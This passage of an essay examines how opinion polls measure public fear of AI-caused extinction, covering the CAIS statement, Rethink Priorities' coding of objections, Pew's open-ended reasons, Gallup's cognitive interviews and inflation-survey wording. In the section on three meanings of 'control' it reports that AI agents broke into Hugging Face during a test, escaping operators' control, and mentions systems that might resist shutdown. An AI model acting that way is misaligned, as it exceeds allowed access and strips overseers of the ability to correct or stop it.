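Like the pollsters' own extinction questions, the sentence doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. The organisers were thinking mainly of future systems. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, distinguished "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" from the threat that future AIs could pose to human existence. Poll respondents who see only the statement can't know that he made this distinction.

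Rethink Priorities put the statement to 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, using the same method as in its April survey. An estimated 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Rethink Priorities also asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, and the results were similar, with 58% in support and 22% opposed.

Other groups have given quite different answers. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports 70% agreement among 1,001 US voters in July 2023. The institute campaigns for regulation, though YouGov did the fieldwork. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites about 40% agreement among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares also put the statement to people who had come to hear Soares talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who answered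 both before and after the event, 93% agreed before it began, as would be expected of that audience.

In Australia, the figure was 80% in early 2024, but accounts of the result differ on what people agreed to. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* refers to preventing "the risk of extinction from AI", while *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) refers to "catastrophic risks". A catastrophe can be much less severe than extinction, so a newspaper reader who saw only the second account would think the question was about a milder risk.

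In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities also asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people put the chance at zero. But the median was 15%, and a minority who gave very high numbers pulled the average up to 26%. Someone who answers 1% can still agree with the statement, because even a 1% chance of everybody dying might well deserve to be a global priority. So the 59% who agreed didn't necessarily expect extinction, or even think it fairly likely.

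The 15% should also be read with caution. Rethink Priorities warned that such answers could depend heavily on how the question is asked, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, found an extreme example of this among 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". Their median answer was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Many people probably mean "possible but unlikely" and choose a number that feels small in the format they are given.

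### The reasons for disagreeing

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published in August 2023, describes a follow-up survey about the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement. A new sample of 1,101 Americans from Prolific read the statement, said whether they agreed and briefly explained why. 342 disagreed. One researcher coded their explanations, and a second reviewed the coding. An explanation could count towards several themes, but only themes it explicitly mentioned. For instance, "AI is nothing to worry about" would not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction.

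| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

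The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages. Even in a random sample of this size, the largest shares could be off by about five points, and this sample was neither random nor weighted. Half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger. The table is good enough to separate common objections from rare ones, but not to rank the second and third most common.

These are shares of the people who disagreed with the statement, not of everyone surveyed. A reader of the Rethink Priorities post on the Effective Altruism Forum was surprised that only 23% of people disbelieved in the risk of extinction. David Moss, who wrote the report, replied that the figure covered only people who had rejected the statement and given this as their reason. Others might disbelieve in the risk but object on different grounds, or agree with the statement anyway. He added that about 30% of the June sample had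 put the chance of extinction at 4% or less. Rethink Priorities made the same mistake in *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, which attributes the view to "23% of respondents" without saying which respondents. It also gives 7.9% as the share who thought AI was not yet a threat, but in the full report that is the share who mentioned both that theme and other priorities.

### Objections to the comparison with nuclear war

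Many people in the largest group objected to the second half of the statement. One thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". Another wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", and a third, "I'm not the biggest fan of AI, but its not that serious". None of these people said AI was safe. A person could think AI has a real chance of ending humanity and still reject the statement because they rank nuclear war well above it.

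Whether people were right to reject the statement depends on what "alongside" means. Rethink Priorities pointed out that readers might take the statement to claim that AI matters as much as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or just that it is one of the dangers governments should work on. The objectors seem to have taken it in the strongest sense. That reading is partly understandable, since the headline of the Center for AI Safety press release described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

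Other people brought up dangers that the statement doesn't mention, especially climate change. One called AI much less urgent than "the state of our air quality and earth literally being on fire", perhaps thinking of the smoke from Canadian wildfires that drifted over much of the United States that summer. Some readers of the forum post thought leaving out climate change was a mistake because it made the statement look right-wing. Another reader guessed that including it would have annoyed people on both sides, but nobody had tested either idea.

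This objection may explain two seemingly conflicting poll results about young people. In April 2023, YouGov found that the young were far more concerned than the old about AI ending humanity. But in Rethink Priorities' June poll, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement, although a majority still supported it. These results could both be true if many young people worry about AI but worry more about the climate. In the follow-up, 43.3% of the younger half of those who disagreed mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Rethink Priorities found this difference in an exploratory analysis, so it wants larger surveys to confirm it.

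### The kind of AI they had in mind

People who objected to the first half of the statement revealed more about what they were picturing. Those who didn't yet see AI as a threat often judged it by the products they used. "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", one complained. Another said AI was "just taking information and rewriting it". A third remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed.

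The warning was about later AI systems, and its organisers would have agreed that Siri wasn't going to kill anybody. Many respondents nevertheless treated the weakness of current systems as enough reason to reject it. They may have had unstated reasons, such as a belief that there would be plenty of time to react. This objection has probably lost more force since 2023 than any other. Someone who relied on Siri's mistakes then might well answer differently after the Hugging Face hack.

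People who trusted in human control pictured AI as a machine that follows instructions. "It will only do as programed", one wrote. Another, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, didn't see why the computer running a dangerous system "cannot just be shut off". A third was sure that companies could control exactly what AI does because they had managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. Rethink Priorities regarded many of these beliefs as misunderstandings. Developers train modern AI systems on huge numbers of examples rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so the systems may do things their developers didn't intend. Still, correcting the misunderstanding might not change anyone's answer, because people can have several reasons for a view and write down only one.

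AI specialists divide along similar lines. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 researchers and engineers, about a tenth of those he had emailed. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Across both clusters, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". That is far more than the 8.8% in the table, but Field gave the experts a statement to respond to, while the members of the public had to come up with the objection themselves.

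Field also found that 77% of his experts thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both opinions. Members of the public who read the statement can surely likewise want a risk taken seriously and still think people exaggerate it.

The respondents who called AI incapable of harm mostly wrote about minds. One didn't think AI could have consciousness. Another thought it had no reason to take over because AIs "don't experience actual emotion". One of the two who mentioned bodies also couldn't see why AI "would want us to be extinct". The statement includes nothing about AI wanting anything or taking over, so these respondents added those ideas themselves. Like the postman and the programmer, they pictured an AI acting on its own, but they found it unbelievable. The version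 they rejected was closer to the postman's, because the claim that computers can't have emotions isn't an objection to the programmer's.

Only ten people (2.9%) mentioned films, and they were mostly explaining other people's fears ("these people watch a little too many sci fi movies"). So the percentage doesn't measure how many respondents picture a film robot when they think of AI. There is better evidence on that question elsewhere.

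Some people rejected the statement but feared AI for other reasons. One thought the risk of extinction was overblown and saw much more danger in "governments around the world using the tech on their own people" than in a rogue AI. The nurse might have similar fears, but she would agree with the statement because she counts misuse as extinction "from AI". Another respondent disagreed because of AI's benefits, but also wrote that it had "damaging power" and needed control "like nuclear weapons", which is close to what the signatories were saying.

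Because of answers like these, Rethink Priorities suggested testing whether warnings that mention extinction persuade fewer people than warnings about other severe harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, have since tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises when the subject is closer to people's own lives, such as lost jobs, strained relationships or mental health. If so, some people who reject a warning about extinction could still count as worried in a poll with a vaguer question.

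### The missing reasons for agreeing

The follow-up survey asked everyone to explain their answer, but Rethink Priorities coded only the reasons given by the 342 people who disagreed. It did not code those from up to 759 people who agreed, were neutral or had no opinion. It found the reasons for agreeing less informative, because many just repeated that AI was a risk. The example it published is "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously". Any of the four invented respondents could have written that. Rethink Priorities left open the possibility of a later analysis, but none seems to have appeared.

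The reasons people gave for disagreeing don't show what the people who agreed had in mind. Even if those who disagreed were rejecting a machine with a will of its own, those who agreed may have pictured something else, such as terrorists using a chatbot. Somebody who pictures that doesn't have to decide whether computers can have feelings or whether anyone can switch them off, and may find the statement easy to agree with for that reason. The people who disagreed may even have pictured an independent AI more often than those who agreed, since it is the version that seems most far-fetched.

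Coding the remaining answers would take little work and would at least show how many people mention a mechanism without being asked for one. There may be few of them if most of the answers are as short as the published example. The Pew Research Center has since asked people who rate AI's risks as high to write down their reasons, but it asked about risks to society in general.

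## Why Americans say AI's risks to society are high

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, asked Americans why they rated AI's risks to society as high. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly selected home addresses, so its samples should represent the public better than Prolific's. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of 5,023 US adults rated the risks of AI "for society as a whole" as high or very high. Another 26% rated them medium, 6% low or very low, and 11% weren't sure.

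In a random half of the sample, Pew then asked everyone who had answered "high" or "very high" for their main reason. Of these 1,515 people, 84% gave an answer. Coders could put one answer into several categories, so the shares published by Pew Research Center (2025) add up to more than 100%.

| Reason | Narrower codes | Share of those asked | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erodes human abilities and connections | Dependence, laziness or less thinking 22%; education and art 4%; makes us less human 3%; social connection 2%; creativity 1% | 27% | 15% |
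| Makes information less accurate | Hard to tell what is real 11%; misinformation 6%; AI mistakes 3% | 18% | 10% |
| Human control of AI | AI taking over 9%; no control over AI 8% | 17% | 10% |
| People using AI for bad purposes | – | 11% | 6% |
| Job loss | – | 9% | 5% |
| Distrust of AI or tech companies | AI is unproven 6%; companies 2%; data 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | Privacy and security 3%; safety 2% | 5% | 3% |
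| Dealing with AI without knowing it | – | 2% | 1% |
| Environment | – | 2% | 1% |
| Inequality | – | 2% | 1% |
| General dislike of AI | – | 1% | 1% |
| Other | – | 6% | 3% |
| Unclear | – | 4% | 2% |
| Don't know | – | <1% | <1% |
| No answer | – | 16% | 9% |

The last column is the share of those asked multiplied by 0.57. For example, 17% of those asked cited control, which is 9.7% of all adults, or about one in ten. More adults may worry about control, because Pew didn't ask people who rated the risks as medium to explain their rating. The shares of those asked could also be off by about two points, so misuse may not be a more common reason than job loss.

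The most common reason in Pew's survey is, roughly, that people will stop thinking for themselves. A teacher feared that children would lose their curiosity, and a woman in her thirties thought that overcoming obstacles was "essential to forming our character". Neither answer involves anyone dying, and none of Pew's categories mentions extinction or mass death. Pew must have put any answer that AI would kill everybody under "AI taking over", "safety" or "other".

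The survey results also give little sign that people were thinking of terrorists, as the nurse was. Pew's label for misuse lists scams and hacking as examples, and the answer that Kennedy and colleagues quote is about criminals faking people's faces and voices.

Earlier questions may have suggested some of these reasons. In the Pew Research Center (2025) questionnaire, respondents had already said how important it was to be able to recognise AI-made pictures, how much control they had over AI in their own lives, and how concerned they were that people's ability to do things on their own would get worse. Those subjects closely match the three largest categories in the table. None of the earlier AI questions mentioned jobs or crime.

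Even so, the worry about dependence is probably real. *How Teens Use and View AI* (Anderson, Sidoti and Bishop, 2026) reports another Pew survey, in which teenagers explained why AI would be good or bad for society. Courthouse News reported that the most common reason among the more sceptical teenagers was overreliance on AI, cited by 34%, followed by job loss, cited by 25%.

### Three meanings of "control"

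The 17% who gave a reason to do with control may not share the programmer's worry that a system will disobey its operators. The one answer that Kennedy and colleagues quote for this category is about regulation. A man in his sixties wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", and expected the technology to outpace any attempt to manage it. His worry would make just as much sense if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

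People can mean at least three things by control of AI. One is personal control, meaning how much say someone has over AI in their own life. A man lacks it if his phone puts AI summaries above every search result and he can't turn them off. Pew found that 57% of Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI is part of their lives, and 61% wanted more say in how it is used, up from 55% in 2024.

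Political control is society's ability to use laws, courts and regulators to decide what companies and governments may do with AI. The man in his sixties expected this control to fail.

Technical control means that the people running an AI system can direct it, correct it and switch it off. OpenAI's agents escaped this control, at least for a time, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. A misaligned agent is a failure of technical control, although weak political control might make one more likely.

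Pew's narrower codes don't separate these meanings. "No control over AI" could refer to any of them, especially as respondents had just answered two questions about control in their own lives. "AI taking over" sounds more like a failure of technical control, but people also say that self-checkouts are taking over. When the teacher wrote of human traits that AI "is slowly taking over from us", she meant traits like curiosity and creativity. Her full answer makes this clear, but if she had written only "AI is taking over", a coder would have had to guess.

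If every answer coded as "AI taking over" described a system seizing power, about 5% of all adults gave that as a main reason, or about 10% if every answer in the control category did. The true figure could be lower than either. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll four months later, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. People can expect that without considering it the main risk to society, but the gap is large enough that many of the 63% may have had something other than a system seizing power in mind.

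More detailed categories can separate some of these meanings. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic used its chatbot, Claude, to interview about 80,500 Claude users in 159 countries. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* explains that the company also used Claude to sort the answers. EMSNow's *What Do 81,000 AI Users Actually Worry About?* reports that 21.9% were concerned about losing human autonomy, and AIScroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* gives figures of 14.7% for governance and 6.7% for existential risk. These categories only roughly correspond to personal, political and technical control, and Claude users are not representative of the American public. Still, a single "control" category would have hidden that concern about existential risk was less than half as common as either of the others.

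A loss-of-control item such as "humans will lose control of AI" has the same problem, since people with any of these meanings in mind can agree with it. The people who agree most strongly may not be the ones who fear a misaligned agent. Someone thinking of search results, or of Congress, may feel that control is already lost and answer "very likely". Someone thinking of a system that resists being switched off is predicting something that may never happen, and may answer only "somewhat likely". If so, a pollster who took "very likely" as a sign of the greatest fear of runaway AI would rank these two people in the wrong order.

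A question's wording can narrow what respondents take "control" to mean. "Too advanced for humans to control" attributes the problem to the system's intelligence, so it mostly rules out personal control, though a respondent might still be thinking of lawmakers who don't understand the technology. "The company that runs an AI system will be unable to shut it down" would be much less ambiguous.

### The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes

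Job loss comes well down Pew's list, but it was by far the most common fear in another American study. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) recruited 330 people through Prolific and matched them to the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants described AI as they would to a friend, rated their fear and hope from 0 to 10, and wrote down what they feared and hoped for. They saw a gallery of the views of 100 prominent people in AI only afterwards, so it can't have influenced what they wrote.

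The researchers grouped the fears into themes and counted how often each came up. The table lists the main themes next to the closest Pew categories. Its row on weaker human abilities and connections combines three themes from the Hall study: less inventive thinking (42 mentions), overreliance on AI (20) and weaker social connections (11).

| Fear | Mentions in the Hall study | Mentions per 100 participants | Share in Pew's survey |
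|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 144 | 44 | 9% |
| Weaker human abilities and connections | 73 | 22 | 27% |
| Irresponsible use of AI | 66 | 20 | 11% |
| Misinformation | 55 | 17 | 18% |
| AI becoming uncontrollable | 49 | 15 | 17% |
| AI gaining consciousness | 19 | 6 | No such category |

The other themes were a lack of transparency in AI decisions (27 mentions), bias (26), loss of privacy (17) and global conflict (17). Extinction wasn't listed as a separate theme, but Moreira and colleagues listed only themes that at least ten participants raised. Some answers about uncontrollable AI may also have included extinction.

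The two studies give fairly similar results except on jobs and irresponsible use. Their agreement on control is partly a coincidence, however. Moreira and colleagues treated a lack of proper regulation as part of irresponsible use, so they might well have put the man in his sixties in that category instead of under uncontrollable AI.

According to the study's abstract, the public "fears AI getting out of control", although participants mentioned jobs about three times as often. Another part of the study supports the claim better. After viewing the gallery, participants imagined themselves ten years in the future and picked, from pairs of aims, the one they wished "we" had spent money on. The 40 aims came from the fears and hopes of the prominent people. "Avoid letting AI operate without human oversight" finished third, and "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" sixth. As with YouGov's questions,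 people gave extinction a good deal of weight once somebody else had brought it up.

"Avoid using AI to develop novel pathogens" finished 34th, even though a new pathogen is one of the more obvious ways AI could help destroy humanity. So participants may have pictured something other than the nurse's virus when they voted for preventing AI from destroying humanity. The phrase "novel pathogens" may also have sounded technical and remote. Participants did care about misuse in general, since "Avoid creating AI that can be used to cause violence" came fifth. Polls that make people choose directly between misuse and autonomous AI are a better test.

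### How often people think of jobs

Part of the difference over jobs comes from the number of answers people could give. Pew asked for one main reason, while Moreira and colleagues asked for fears in general and required at least 70 characters. Someone who considers job loss the second-worst thing about AI would probably mention it to Moreira and colleagues but not to Pew. But room for more answers should also have made the other themes more common than in Pew's survey, and most were not.

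It probably matters more that Pew asked about risks to society, while Moreira and colleagues asked people about their own fears. Job loss is a common personal fear. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% worry about it happening to them or someone they live with. A person can dread this without thinking that it makes AI a high risk to society.

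An older Pew survey fits this explanation. In November 2021, Pew asked the 37% of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life to explain why. *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that 19% of them mentioned job loss, the most common answer, followed by privacy, surveillance and hacking at 16%. Only 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful, 8% mentioned misuse, and 7% mentioned relying on AI too much. However, this survey asked a different question, and ChatGPT came out a year later, so people's main worries may have changed since.

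The two studies' respondents also differed. Pew asked only people who rated the risks as high for their reasons, while Moreira and colleagues included everyone, and their participants were on average slightly more hopeful than fearful. Job loss may be the one thing that worries people who are otherwise fairly relaxed about AI. Prolific's members also earn money from small online tasks, many of which AI can do, so they may have more reason than most to think about being replaced.

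Results from other open-ended questions fall between these two. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, job loss was the most common theme in answers about how AI would change things over the next five years, but only about one in five of those who answered mentioned it or related economic harms. Among Anthropic's Claude users, 22.3% mentioned jobs and the economy, which came second to unreliable answers.

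Far more people say they worry about job loss when a pollster names it. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, two months after 9% gave job loss as a main reason in Pew's survey. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of adults now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Pew's open-ended question therefore greatly understates how many people expect job losses, but the 71% figure is weak evidence of how many consider them the worst thing about AI.

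Job loss is familiar enough to come to mind when someone reads a survey question about extinction, but they would still have to connect it with the end of humanity. One participant in the Hall study feared that companies would prefer AI because it doesn't need health insurance or time off, and Moreira and colleagues describe how this could lead to poverty and social unrest. Someone who expects the consequences to become severe enough could mean "destroy humanity" almost literally. Others may use the word "destroy" loosely, like the teenagers who, according to Courthouse News, feared that AI could "destroy young people's minds". Their fear suggests that people can read an extinction question figuratively without having jobs in mind.

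### Risks to society and the risk of extinction

Pew asked about risks to society in general, so its percentages don't measure concern about extinction. In the same month, 43% of YouGov's respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. If everyone with this concern also rated the risks to society as high, they would make up about three-quarters of the 57% who gave that rating in Pew's survey. But at most 28% of the people Pew asked for a reason mentioned control or misuse, the categories closest to describing how AI could end humanity. On that assumption, most people concerned about extinction wrote about something else.

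People who told Pew they worry that AI will make students lazy may not have that in mind when a pollster asks about human extinction. They may have named only the risk that seemed most pressing, and might have described something quite different if Pew had asked how AI could cause extinction. Others may rate the risks as very high because they expect people to lose the ability to think, yet consider extinction absurd.

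When many Americans think about AI, the things that come to mind most easily seem to include fake videos, layoffs and people who let a chatbot think for them. To find out whether such things affect answers about extinction, a pollster would have to ask respondents to explain those answers.

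## Gallup's interviews about what AI questions mean to people

Cognitive interviews can supply such explanations from individual respondents. Pew Research Center's *Using cognitive interviewing to design survey questions about democracy* says the follow-up questions often cover what information participants drew on, what particular words meant to them and whether anything was confusing. Pew's interviews took about an hour each. Dorer and Neuert (2024) mention another technique, thinking aloud, in which participants talk while they work out an answer. This gives them less time to forget a passing image or replace it with something more respectable, though some people find it hard to talk and think at once.

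The invented script below shows how an interviewer could test YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race. The participant has just answered "somewhat concerned".

| Interviewer's probe | What the reply could reveal |
|---|---|
| What went through your mind as you answered? | The picture, if there was one, before the interviewer has suggested anything |
| In your own words, what is this question asking? | Whether "the end of the human race" means that everybody dies |
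| What did you take "AI" to mean here? | A chatbot, a robot, a future system or nothing definite |
| Did you have any idea of how it would happen? | A mechanism, or the lack of one |
| When did you imagine it happening? | Whether the participant meant ten years or a thousand |
| Who or what would be responsible? | Misuse, an AI acting on its own, or both |
| What would have made you choose "very concerned"? | Whether the answer rests on likelihood, severity or feeling |
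| How easy was it to choose an answer? | Whether the participant had a view before the interview |

The order of the probes matters because each one can give the participant new ideas. Someone who mentions terrorists in reply to the first probe was probably already thinking of them, while someone who mentions them only when asked who would be responsible may have just thought of them.

The bookkeeper might answer the second probe by saying the question is about whether people will go on living like human beings. The interviewer wouldn't correct her. If several participants gave similar answers, the researchers could change the wording to "the death of every human being" and test it on new people.

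Pew revised a question in this way during interviews in Australia and the United Kingdom. It first asked whether any political party was a threat to the nation's democracy. Hardly anyone named one, because participants took a "threat to democracy" to mean defying the will of the people or rigging elections. In later interviews, Pew asked about a threat to the nation's "long-term success", which most participants found easier to understand.

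Pew also asked whether a leader could acceptably ban protests in the capital. Nearly every participant accepted a ban in rare circumstances. In an ordinary poll this would have looked like wide tolerance of undemocratic behaviour, but follow-up questions showed that participants were often thinking of the Covid lockdowns. Pew decided that reporting the result would be misleading and set the question aside. Participants had generally understood the wording, but many had answered with a recent event in mind. The Hugging Face hack could have a similar effect on answers about AI.

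### What 48 people understood by "AI"

Gallup, an American polling company, is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll, in partnership with Microsoft. Local interviewers tested the draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025. Some participants used AI and others did not. Lau and Nugroho describe the results in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* but give no counts.

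Forty-eight interviews are too few to estimate how common each reading of a question is, but they are enough to discover most of the common readings. If Gallup had picked its participants at random, it would have had a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁸) of interviewing at least one person with a reading shared by one person in ten. For a reading shared by one person in fifty, the chance would have been 62%. Within a single country, with 12 interviews on average, Gallup would have had a 28% chance of missing even the one-in-ten reading.

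The interviewers first asked what AI meant, without giving examples. Participants generally talked about chatbots, and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general.

Gallup also tried a definition of AI as technology that lets devices do "things that usually require human thinking", but it confused participants more than it helped them. The final definition lists common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and gives examples of AI tools that people in each country are likely to know.

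People spoke more thoughtfully when asked whether AI's future made them feel "more hopeful or more worried" than when asked the other general opinion questions, but many rejected the choice between the two. A woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant wasn't very worried personally but feared for other people's jobs, especially those of people starting their careers. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry.

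This change affects how to read the first results, published in September 2026. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. The woman in India could have been counted on both sides of that comparison. A country can therefore be mostly positive about AI and still contain many worried people, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries. A pollster who asked only about extinction would find this worry without learning that people are also hopeful.

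Gallup had also wondered whether people who know of AI but don't use it could give informed answers. Many of them gave sensible reasons for their views, and one nonuser in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Some of the Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety's warning in 2023 seemed to know less about how AI works than this nonuser did. Gallup is still checking how well nonusers understand its questions, and its published findings don't cover any question about extinction. Still, the interviews are a reason not to dismiss nonusers' fears as ignorance.

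### A man who thought AI would kill us

One South African participant brought up AI killing people while talking about his feelings. He was proud of ChatGPT, which he called the 15th employee of his company, but he was uneasy about what AI would do to jobs in his country, and he was afraid. "This thing is gonna kill us", he said, because if AI knows how people think, "it knows our weaknesses. It knows all this personal information".

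Of the four invented respondents, the South African sounds most like the programmer. In his account, AI kills people without anyone using it as a weapon, and it needs knowledge rather than a robot's body. But he explained only how AI could defeat people, not why it would try. The programmer's reason is that people might get in the way of the system's goal. The South African may have assumed that anything able to exploit people will do so, as the postman does when he thinks of the *Terminator*.

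His words also fit the other two pictures, though less well. Fraudsters and governments want personal information, so he may have feared whoever gets hold of it, which would make his fear similar to the nurse's. Or he may have meant "kill us" as a shopkeeper does when complaining that higher rents will kill the business. He employed people and, like the bookkeeper, worried about jobs. But a list of people's weaknesses is more useful to an enemy than to a rival for their jobs, so he probably meant something close to what he said.

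One follow-up question, such as "What would it do with that information?", might have settled the matter. Gallup was testing a question about feelings, so it had no particular need to ask.

### Chatbots and the end of humanity

If people understand AI to mean chatbots, it isn't clear what they think a pollster is asking about when the question is whether AI will end humanity. The South African seems to have meant the same AI throughout, since "this thing" was apparently the AI he counted among his staff. Others may switch to a different meaning, just as people think of different dogs when asked "Do you like dogs?" and "Are you afraid of dogs?" A woman who thinks of ChatGPT when asked what AI is may think of a military computer when asked whether AI will end the human race, because the program that helps with her emails doesn't seem capable of it. If most people do this, Gallup's finding about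 chatbots is little help in interpreting answers to extinction items.

She might instead think about what harm the chatbot could do. She could then dismiss the whole idea, as some Americans did in 2023 when they thought of Siri's mistakes. She could also think of the nurse's virus, or of the bookkeeper's world of people who no longer think for themselves. Or she might imagine a chatbot after another twenty years of improvement, which could resemble the programmer's system, without having a theory about its goals.

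Many YouGov respondents apparently gave "technology" its everyday meaning even in a question about extinction, and respondents may treat "AI" similarly. But films have given "AI" a second familiar meaning that "technology" lacks, so the comparison is far from decisive.

A split sample would be a better test. Half the respondents could read Gallup's definition before a question about extinction, and the other half could get only the question. If the group that read the definition were much less concerned, many people in the other group must have been thinking of something more than today's chatbots.

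A definition of that kind suits a survey of who uses AI. A meeting paper from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, likewise recommends asking about particular activities or areas of use rather than "a broad or abstract concept of AI". But the definition would be a poor choice for a regular poll about extinction. The programmer is worried about systems that nobody uses yet, and a list of everyday uses would draw respondents' attention away from those systems.

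### How interviews changed a question about inflation

Economists have faced a similar problem with a question that seemed much simpler. For about thirty years, the University of Michigan's consumer survey had asked Americans how much they expected "prices in general" to change. Central banks care about the answers because expectations of inflation affect what people buy, save and demand in wages. *Improving Survey Measures of Household Inflation Expectations* (Bruine de Bruin, Potter and colleagues, 2010) describes a project by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and its partners to find out how people understood this question.

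In the summer of 2007, as part of a three-stage project, researchers held cognitive interviews by telephone. Some participants thought the question was about inflation, while others thought it was about what they paid, particularly for food and petrol. When the interviewers asked about the "rate of inflation" instead, participants were less likely to think of particular prices.

The researchers then surveyed about 700 members of an online panel on how they interpreted the two wordings, and found the same pattern as in the few interviews. From November 2007, they put both questions to another group roughly every six weeks. Forecasts of the "rate of inflation" were generally lower than answers to the other question, and people disagreed less about them. They also rose less when petrol prices shot up in 2008 and fell less when petrol became cheaper again. People found the new wording slightly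 harder, but the share who skipped it was less than one percentage point higher.

The same people answered both questions, so this was not an experiment. *Measuring expectations of inflation* (Bruine de Bruin, van der Klaauw and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment from the Netherlands. In April 2014, 1,391 people answered online or face to face, and the researchers randomly assigned each person's method and question wording. The table gives the median forecasts for the next 12 months.

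| How people answered | "Prices in general" | "Inflation" |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Online | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Changing the wording moved the median by half a percentage point, which is a lot when actual Dutch inflation that year was 1.0%. Moving from an interviewer to a website made as much difference. The averages were less consistent. In the online group's first answers, the average was actually higher for "inflation" (2.8%) than for "prices in general" (2.4%), and wording had no clear effect in an overall comparison of averages. A few very high forecasts can distort an average, so the medians are probably the better guide, but the experiment doesn't show a large effect on every measure.

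People who think of their own shopping probably forecast more inflation because they tend to remember the biggest price rises. In the American study, people who knew less about finance were more likely to think of particular prices, which partly explained why forecasts differed between social groups.

In the inflation surveys, vivid prices affected both the trend and the differences between groups. Vivid news about AI could be affecting YouGov's figures on extinction in the same way.

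The New York Fed went on to use "inflation" in its own monthly survey. In a speech for the bank, McAndrews (2014) explained that new questions go through cognitive interviews before a pilot test. But a question that people understand more consistently doesn't necessarily give more useful results. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) argues that since the recent surge in inflation, the Michigan survey, which kept "prices in general", has measured households' expectations more accurately than the New York Fed's. Other household surveys have produced results similar to Michigan's, including one of around 20,000 households each quarter. The Michigan and New York Fed surveys differ in more than wording, so this doesn't refute the earlier findings.

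Nobody can check answers about extinction against the outcome, as economists can when they compare price forecasts with later prices, so pollsters depend even more on knowing what respondents meant.

### The missing interviews about extinction

A limited search of the web and research databases in late 2026 found no published cognitive interviews on survey questions about human extinction or loss of control over AI. Polling companies may have tested their questions privately, or published results that the search missed.

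Rethink Priorities seemed the likeliest source of such interviews. In its April 2023 poll report, it announced a qualitative project on how people think about its questions. It wanted to measure "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions", which are views that respondents make up on the spot when asked. The worry is reasonable, since people will answer survey questions even about fictitious topics, as Bruine de Bruin and colleagues note. The search found no interviews from the project. That August, Rethink Priorities published respondents' reasons for rejecting the extinction warning. These may have come from the project, but the respondents typed short explanations online, with no interviewer to ask what they meant.

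Academic researchers use a loss-of-control item too. The psychologists Schepman and Rodway included the statement "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people" in their 20-item General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale. The statement appears, for example, in *AI literacy as a potential mediator between attitude and self-efficacy*, a study of nurses in children's intensive care. A respondent could agree with it while thinking of a machine that seizes power, an app that controls delivery drivers' work or a teenager who can't stop talking to a chatbot.

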